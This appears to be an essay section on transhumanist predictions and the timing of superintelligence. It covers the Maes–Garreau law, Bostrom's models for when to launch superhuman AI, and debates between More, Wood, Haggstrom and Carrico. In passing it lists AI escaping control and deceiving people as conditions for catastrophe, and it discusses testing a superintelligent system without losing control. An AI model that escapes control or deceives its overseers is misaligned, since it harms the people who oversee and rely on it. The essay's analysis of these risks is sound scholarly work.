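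The boldest forecasters did overshoot. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, described superintelligence arriving within about three years. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the first year of their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They found that measurable progress ran at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75 per cent. These scores cover short periods in which forecasters could compare their guesses with new models every few months. Armstrong and Sotala point out that experts judge best when they get such quick feedback. Someone who predicts uploading for 2040 gets none, so Todd's results are very weak evidence about the accuracy of forecasts that far ahead.

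### Rescue just in time

Critics have long suspected that people who hope technology will save them from death predict that it will arrive before they die. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, named this the Maes–Garreau law in 2007. Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, had collected public predictions of uploading and compared each date with the year in which the forecaster would turn seventy. Kelly relayed Rodney Brooks's account that the two years matched for every forecaster. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports that nobody kept the data.

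Armstrong and Sotala tested the law on predictions of AI. They started from a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for AI about as capable as a person. They could estimate when the forecaster would die for 55 of these. If the law held, most of the dates should have fallen close to that year, but only 12, or 22 per cent, came within five years of it. That is roughly what chance would produce if the gaps were spread evenly over about fifty years. About half of the predictions for which ages were available put AI after the forecaster's likely death, which is hard to explain as wishful thinking.

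AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, tried another test on a later version of the same data. If everyone expected AI to arrive when they were eighty, a 30-year-old would predict it in fifty years and a 60-year-old in twenty, and the correlation between age and predicted time would be −1. The correlation in the data was −0.017, which is close to zero.

This evidence is about predictions of AI, and may not apply to people who predicted technology that would save their own lives. Human-level AI wouldn't obviously save anyone's life, whereas uploading would, and Maes's lost survey was about uploading. AI Impacts thinks the Maes-Garreau law may well hold for such predictions. The forecasts discussed here fit the law only loosely. Drexler would be 60 at the forecast date of 2015, and Yudkowsky would be 61 when uploading arrived in 2040. Kurzweil, who takes hundreds of supplements a day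 to improve his chances of living until 2045, will be 97 that year.

Armstrong and Sotala did find a different pattern, in which 34 of the 95 predictions put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. Such a date is near enough to make the forecaster's work seem important, but far enough off that nobody can prove it wrong for most of a career. They also reported that experts and non-experts were equally prone to choosing such dates. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that they had misread a spreadsheet column that recorded how each person had reached the prediction, taking it to show whether the person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. When Armstrong sorted the forecasters again, 54 per cent of those working on general AI had chosen a date 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27 per cent of other AI researchers. The mistake did not affect the test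 of the Maes–Garreau law.

The transhumanists' dates fit this habit much better than they fit anyone's life expectancy. In 1995 Drexler predicted nanotechnology in 20 years. In 2000 Yudkowsky predicted AI in 20 years, and Joy thought assemblers quite likely within the same period. Humanity+ reported a guess of about 15 years for the first assembler. In 2005 Kurzweil expected a machine to pass the Turing test in 24 years, and the middle of Vinge's window was also 24 years away when he announced it. The main exceptions are Yudkowsky's dates for nanotechnology and uploading, which were 10 and 40 years ahead respectively.

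## Does wanting to survive favour faster or slower AI?

If AI cures ageing in 2046, most people who are 80 in 2026 will have died by then, but the delay will make little difference to the species. Transhumanists have wanted to save themselves, everyone now alive and the species, and these aims can require very different speeds of AI development. Yudkowsky's Plan put the species first in 2000. In 2003, Nick Bostrom compared what speed is worth to someone who cares about all future people and to someone who cares only about people whose existence doesn't depend on our choices.

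### Future people and living people

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with an argument for speed that looks overwhelming. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, each second's delay in settling them would prevent more than ten trillion possible lives, or about 10²⁹ if the settlers were minds running on computers built with molecular nanotechnology. A standard utilitarian wants as much well-being as possible, regardless of whose it is, so settling the supercluster even a second sooner would seem to do more good than almost anything else.

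But humanity also has to survive long enough to settle the galaxies, which will last for billions of years. A 1 per cent chance of losing a billion-year future is as bad, on average, as starting that future ten million years late. Bostrom therefore concluded that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. This kind of utilitarian should always choose safety over speed when the two conflict.

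Bostrom then considered a "person-affecting" view, on which our duties are mainly to people who exist now or will exist anyway. On this view, extinction is bad because it harms those people, not because it prevents others from being born. If nobody now alive will live to see the galaxies settled, each of us would lose about 40 years of life to extinction. That would be a disaster on roughly the scale of world poverty or disease, and he saw no easy way to decide which to tackle first.

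But some people alive today might live much longer than that. Technological forecasts are so unreliable that he thought it overconfident to put the chance below 1 per cent. If these people could gain perhaps billions of years of life, "it is crucial that extant people be saved", and speed matters because they are dying while they wait. Someone who holds this view has to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age.

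Even some people who care about the far future dispute the rule that safety always comes first. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from the research group Forethought, argues that we can improve the long-term future in many ways besides preventing existential disasters, so preventing them should not be the only priority. This gives little reason to hurry, since a delay of a few years is still trivial compared with a billion years.

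### How long is it worth waiting?

A small model shows where the aims part. Suppose that launching a superhuman AI today carries a risk *p* of killing everyone, and that otherwise it soon cures ageing. Waiting *D* years would lower the risk to *q*, but a fraction *m* of the people still alive would die each year. Waiting gives a person alive today the better chance of reaching a long life if

(1 − *q*)(1 − *m*)ᴰ > 1 − *p*

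Suppose *p* is 20 per cent, *q* is 10 per cent and *m* is 1 per cent. Launching now gives an 80 per cent chance of survival. Waiting ten years raises it slightly, to 81.4 per cent, but waiting twenty lowers it to 73.6 per cent.

The same inequality applies to the other aims with a different value of *m*. For the species, *m* is the annual chance that something other than AI wipes out humanity, which might be 0.1 per cent. For one person, *m* is that person's chance of dying in a year, around 5 per cent at age 80.

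| Whose survival | Annual risk while waiting | Chance after 10 years | Chance after 20 years | Longest wait worth making |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The species | 0.1% | 89.1% | 88.2% | 118 years |
| The average person now alive | 1% | 81.4% | 73.6% | 11.7 years |
| An 80-year-old | 5% | 53.9% | 32.3% | 2.3 years |

A healthy 25-year-old has an annual risk similar to the one in the first row. Waiting would be almost as reasonable for that person as for the species for a decade or two, until age began to raise the risk.

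Cryonics would strengthen the case for waiting, because people who died before the launch could still be revived after it. If it saved half of those who died, waiting twenty years would give an 81.8 per cent chance of survival and would again be better than launching now. For waiting to be better, cryonics would have to save at least 39 per cent of them, which is higher than most published estimates of the chance that it works. Nearly everyone would also have to sign up.

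The model leaves out the ordinary years that people live while they wait. If the AI kills everyone in the end, those years are all that waiting gains them. Someone who mainly wants to see their children grow up should therefore wait longer than the table suggests. The model also assumes that delay makes AI safer, which would be false if researchers wasted the time or less careful developers caught up.

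### Surgery or Russian roulette?

Den Otter called superhuman AI "Russian roulette" in 2000. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom instead compares it to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease. He deliberately takes the person-affecting view and leaves future generations for later work.

Its simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives an average of 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

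(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever *x* is below 97.1 per cent. If the AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33.3 per cent.

The first figure is based on average life expectancy, which can rise even if most people die. In a footnote, Bostrom allows the risk to stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. One critic pointed out that a launch certain to kill 97 per cent of people would then count as worthwhile under the model if the remaining 3 per cent could live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would call this saving lives, even though average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42.

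A more realistic choice is when to launch. Bostrom supposes that safety research lowers the risk by a steady proportion each year. The best time to wait is then

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p* is the risk today, *m*₀ is the annual death rate before the launch (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and *r* measures how fast the risk falls. If safety work removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, *r* is about 0.105, and the best time to launch under the formula is when the risk has fallen to 18.6 per cent. After that, waiting another year would lose more life to ordinary deaths than the extra safety would save. A risk that starts at 20 per cent takes about eight months to fall to that level, and one that starts at 50 per cent takes more than nine years.

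Bostrom then adds further considerations one at a time. The results below all assume the same 10 per cent annual progress on safety.

| What the model takes into account | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8.1 months | 9.4 years |
| Also values each later year 3% less | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Also assumes life after AI is twice as good | none | 6.7 years |
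| Also assumes extra years matter less to people who already have many | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

These waits depend heavily on the death rate, and the one Bostrom uses is too high for this purpose. A constant 2.5 per cent a year gives an average of 40 more years, but real death rates start low and climb with age. The paper gives a figure of 170,000 deaths a day, which is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75 per cent of the world's population. The rate will rise as the people now alive get older, so 1 per cent is a fair figure for the next decade or so.

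With 1 per cent in the formula, the wait in the first row grows from 8 months to 8.6 years, and from 9.4 years to about 17. It grows less in the third row, where later years count for less and life after AI is assumed to be better: from nothing to about a year and a half, and from 6.7 years to about 10. Even so, the advice to wait only a few months comes partly from overstating how many people would die during the wait.

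*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* exists in two versions, which state its conclusion with different degrees of confidence. The PDF on Bostrom's website says it becomes "clear" that our life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon. The version posted to an online forum says "plausible", which fits the calculations better.

### When to pause, and who can afford to

Bostrom thinks a pause would do most good after developers have built a superintelligent system and before they release it widely, because researchers could then study the system itself. In one scenario, the risk falls at an annual rate of 70 per cent for the first three or four months, at 25 per cent for the following year, and slowly after that. A 20 per cent risk would drop to about 10.5 per cent in 1.3 years, which is the best time to launch under the model. In some scenarios it is even better to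 hurry through the earlier stages to reach this period of fast progress sooner, a strategy Bostrom summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The plan works only if people can build such a system and run tests on it without losing control. Anyone who expects a superhuman AI to be dangerous as soon as it runs, as Yudkowsky does, will want to stop before that point. Bostrom also assumes the rates of progress, since nobody has yet studied a superintelligent system.

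He lists many ways in which a pause could backfire. It might come too early and leave people unwilling to pause again when it mattered. Development might move into military programmes or to less careful countries. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced suddenly when it ended. A temporary ban might also become permanent. He therefore says that his models do not, on their own, support any particular policy.

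People who agreed about the risks would still disagree about when to launch AI, because the old and the sick have the least time to wait and people with miserable lives have less to lose. Bostrom argues that a society which gives extra weight to its worst-off members should therefore launch sooner than his other models suggest.

Someone who thinks 70 years is a full life would disagree, because on that view the old have already had a full life and the young could miss out on one. Bostrom replies that we tire of old age because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people in poor health still want to live, but much weaker evidence of how anyone would value their nine-hundredth year.

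The older transhumanist projects matter here because any other way of keeping people alive would mean fewer deaths while AI is delayed to make it safer. Suppose that doctors became confident of slowing age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years. Bostrom calculates that we could then spend 50 years on AI safety, and fewer people would die in that time than now die in ten years. One reader of the paper thought the same reasoning made a strong case for cryonics. Bostrom agreed that better cryonics would justify a longer wait, but noted that hardly anyone signs up for it, and had more hope for medicine that slows ageing.

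### Is a longer life all that people want?

Olle Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician, reads the timing paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. He writes that he is 58 and that the race towards superintelligence affects his chances of reaching 65. Even at a death rate of 1 per cent a year, his chance of dying from ordinary causes before then would be only about 7 per cent, so he can see AI catastrophe as the greater threat to his life without thinking it very likely. People who want to survive can reach opposite conclusions about how fast AI should advance, depending on how large and how near they think the danger is.

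Other readers objected that people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. A woman of 85 might refuse a good chance of rejuvenation if it put her grandchildren at risk. Bostrom's paper suggests that such concerns roughly cancel out, because the young also want their parents and grandparents to live. That may be right within families, but many people also seem to want humanity to continue after everyone now alive has died, and that wish only favours caution.

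In the discussion, Bostrom said that he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth about ethics, and that he was working out what one part of a more complicated view implies. He also thought that governments in practice behave more as if they were serving their present citizens than all possible future people. A critic replied that governments do plan decades ahead for nuclear waste and the climate. Both claims are true, but how governments behave does not establish how much weight future people ought to get.

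The models also treat death as the worst outcome, but several readers feared that whoever controlled a superintelligence might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Suppose that a failed launch brings 1,400 years of misery instead of death, and that each miserable year is as bad as a good year is good. Launching now then beats never launching only if the chance of failure is below about 49 per cent, compared with 97 per cent if failure means death. A person who thinks such outcomes are at all likely has a selfish reason to slow down.

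### Max More and David Wood

Max More, who had brought the Extropians together, argued against halting AI in a 2023 article. In *The rise of AI*, the futurist David Wood (2023), who organises the London Futurists, summarised the article and replied to it. According to Wood, More thought the existential risk was very small and wanted people to consider "existential opportunity" as well, since advanced AI might make life far better than we have imagined.

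To support this, More borrowed a list of eight conditions from the writer Rohit Krishnan. The AI would have to be really intelligent, act as an agent, be able to affect the world, escape control, be the only one of its kind, have an alien morality, improve itself and deceive people. If a catastrophe requires all eight, we can multiply their probabilities. At 50 per cent each, the result is 0.4 per cent.

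Wood objected that an AI catastrophe could happen in several ways, because somebody might hack a system, its designers might make a mistake, or it might interact badly with other AIs. He wanted to add up the probabilities of these routes, so that each one raises the total. Adding them counts some cases more than once, but the error is small when the probabilities are small. Five independent routes with a 3 per cent chance each add up to 15 per cent, and the exact figure is 14.1 per cent.

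More's multiplication needs the same care as the cryonics estimates, because the conditions are not independent. An AI that is intelligent, acts as an agent and improves itself is much more likely to escape control than an AI picked at random. If each of More's eight conditions is given a probability of 80 per cent, the result is 17 per cent, about forty times the earlier one. Some of the conditions also seem unnecessary, since two hostile AIs would be no safer than one and a sufficiently powerful AI might not need to deceive anybody. Wood's argument is stronger, though we cannot tell from his list how likely any of the routes is.

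They also disagreed about regulation. More complained that precautionary rules treat an invention as dangerous until someone proves it safe, and prevent people from learning by trial and error. Wood accepted trial and error where a failure would do only local harm, but not where it could ruin everyone. He thought More had left out the most promising course, which was to keep developing AI while looking for a safer way to do it. He compared this to looking for a place to bridge a dangerous river to reach a fertile valley, instead of turning back or plunging in.

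More is surely right that caution can lead to deaths, and the waiting model quantifies this loss. But in the same model, waiting ten years is better than not waiting if it would halve a 20 per cent risk. An argument against all delay therefore works only if the risk is low or delay would do little to reduce it.

### Opinion in 2026

Well-known transhumanists still hold nearly every position on how fast AI should be developed. Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026) reports that at the online debate in January 2026, Yudkowsky maintained that if anyone builds a superintelligence whose workings nobody understands, everyone will die. More argued that too much caution does existential harm of its own. Anders Sandberg took a middle view, in which the risks are real but several imperfect layers of defence might be enough. Mindplex reports that some participants stressed the danger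 of not building AI at all.

Max More has become less confident about what AI will deliver soon. In a conversation described by Turing Church, he doubted that the designs behind today's language models will lead to superintelligence or solve ageing in the immediate future. His interviewer, who used to find the Extropians' dates unrealistic, now expected rapid progress. If More is right about ageing, there is less to gain by hurrying, because people would face the risks of advanced AI years before they had a cure. If he is also right about superintelligence, the worst of those risks are further off too.

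Wood still wants to steer the development of AI. In *An audacious singularity analogy* (Wood, 2025), he writes that warning people about the dangers of advanced AI is necessary but not enough to bring about a good outcome. The views described here come from a few prominent people, most of whom have argued with one another since the 1990s, and may not represent transhumanists in general.

### What about people who need help now?

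Dale Carrico, a critic of transhumanism who teaches rhetoric, thought the discussion drew attention away from present needs. In an exchange on his blog in 2007, he argued that people learn to handle future problems by working together on today's. He was willing to discuss existential risks democratically, but he thought that talk of extreme dangers and godlike technologies encouraged people to hand power to experts and the police. He also considered superintelligent AI so improbable that estimating when it would arrive was pointless.

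A commenter called "Utilitarian" agreed with much of this, including the complaint that some transhumanists made ridiculous claims about how soon they could build AI, but still thought Bostrom's argument justified giving less weight to near-term well-being. The commenter argued that if a donation would save a hundred times as many lives in Botswana as in San Francisco, it should all go to Botswana, without implying that lives in San Francisco mattered less. The commenter also pointed out that governments were slow to look for dangerous asteroids because they waited too long for certainty about the threat.

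The Botswana comparison works when we know roughly how many lives each donation saves. Estimates of what a donation does for AI safety or life extension are mostly guesses, so a large estimated multiple should not persuade anyone to give up everything else. However, Carrico's confidence that superintelligent AI was too unlikely to plan for now looks misplaced.

For anyone who wants people now alive to live very long lives, the choice is also less stark than either of them made it, because vaccines, clean water and ordinary medicine keep people alive while they wait. In the model above, cutting the annual death rate from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent would raise the average person's chance of survival with a 20-year wait from 73.6 to 76.6 per cent. It would also extend the maximum worthwhile wait from 11.7 to 14.7 years, giving researchers three more years to make AI safe.
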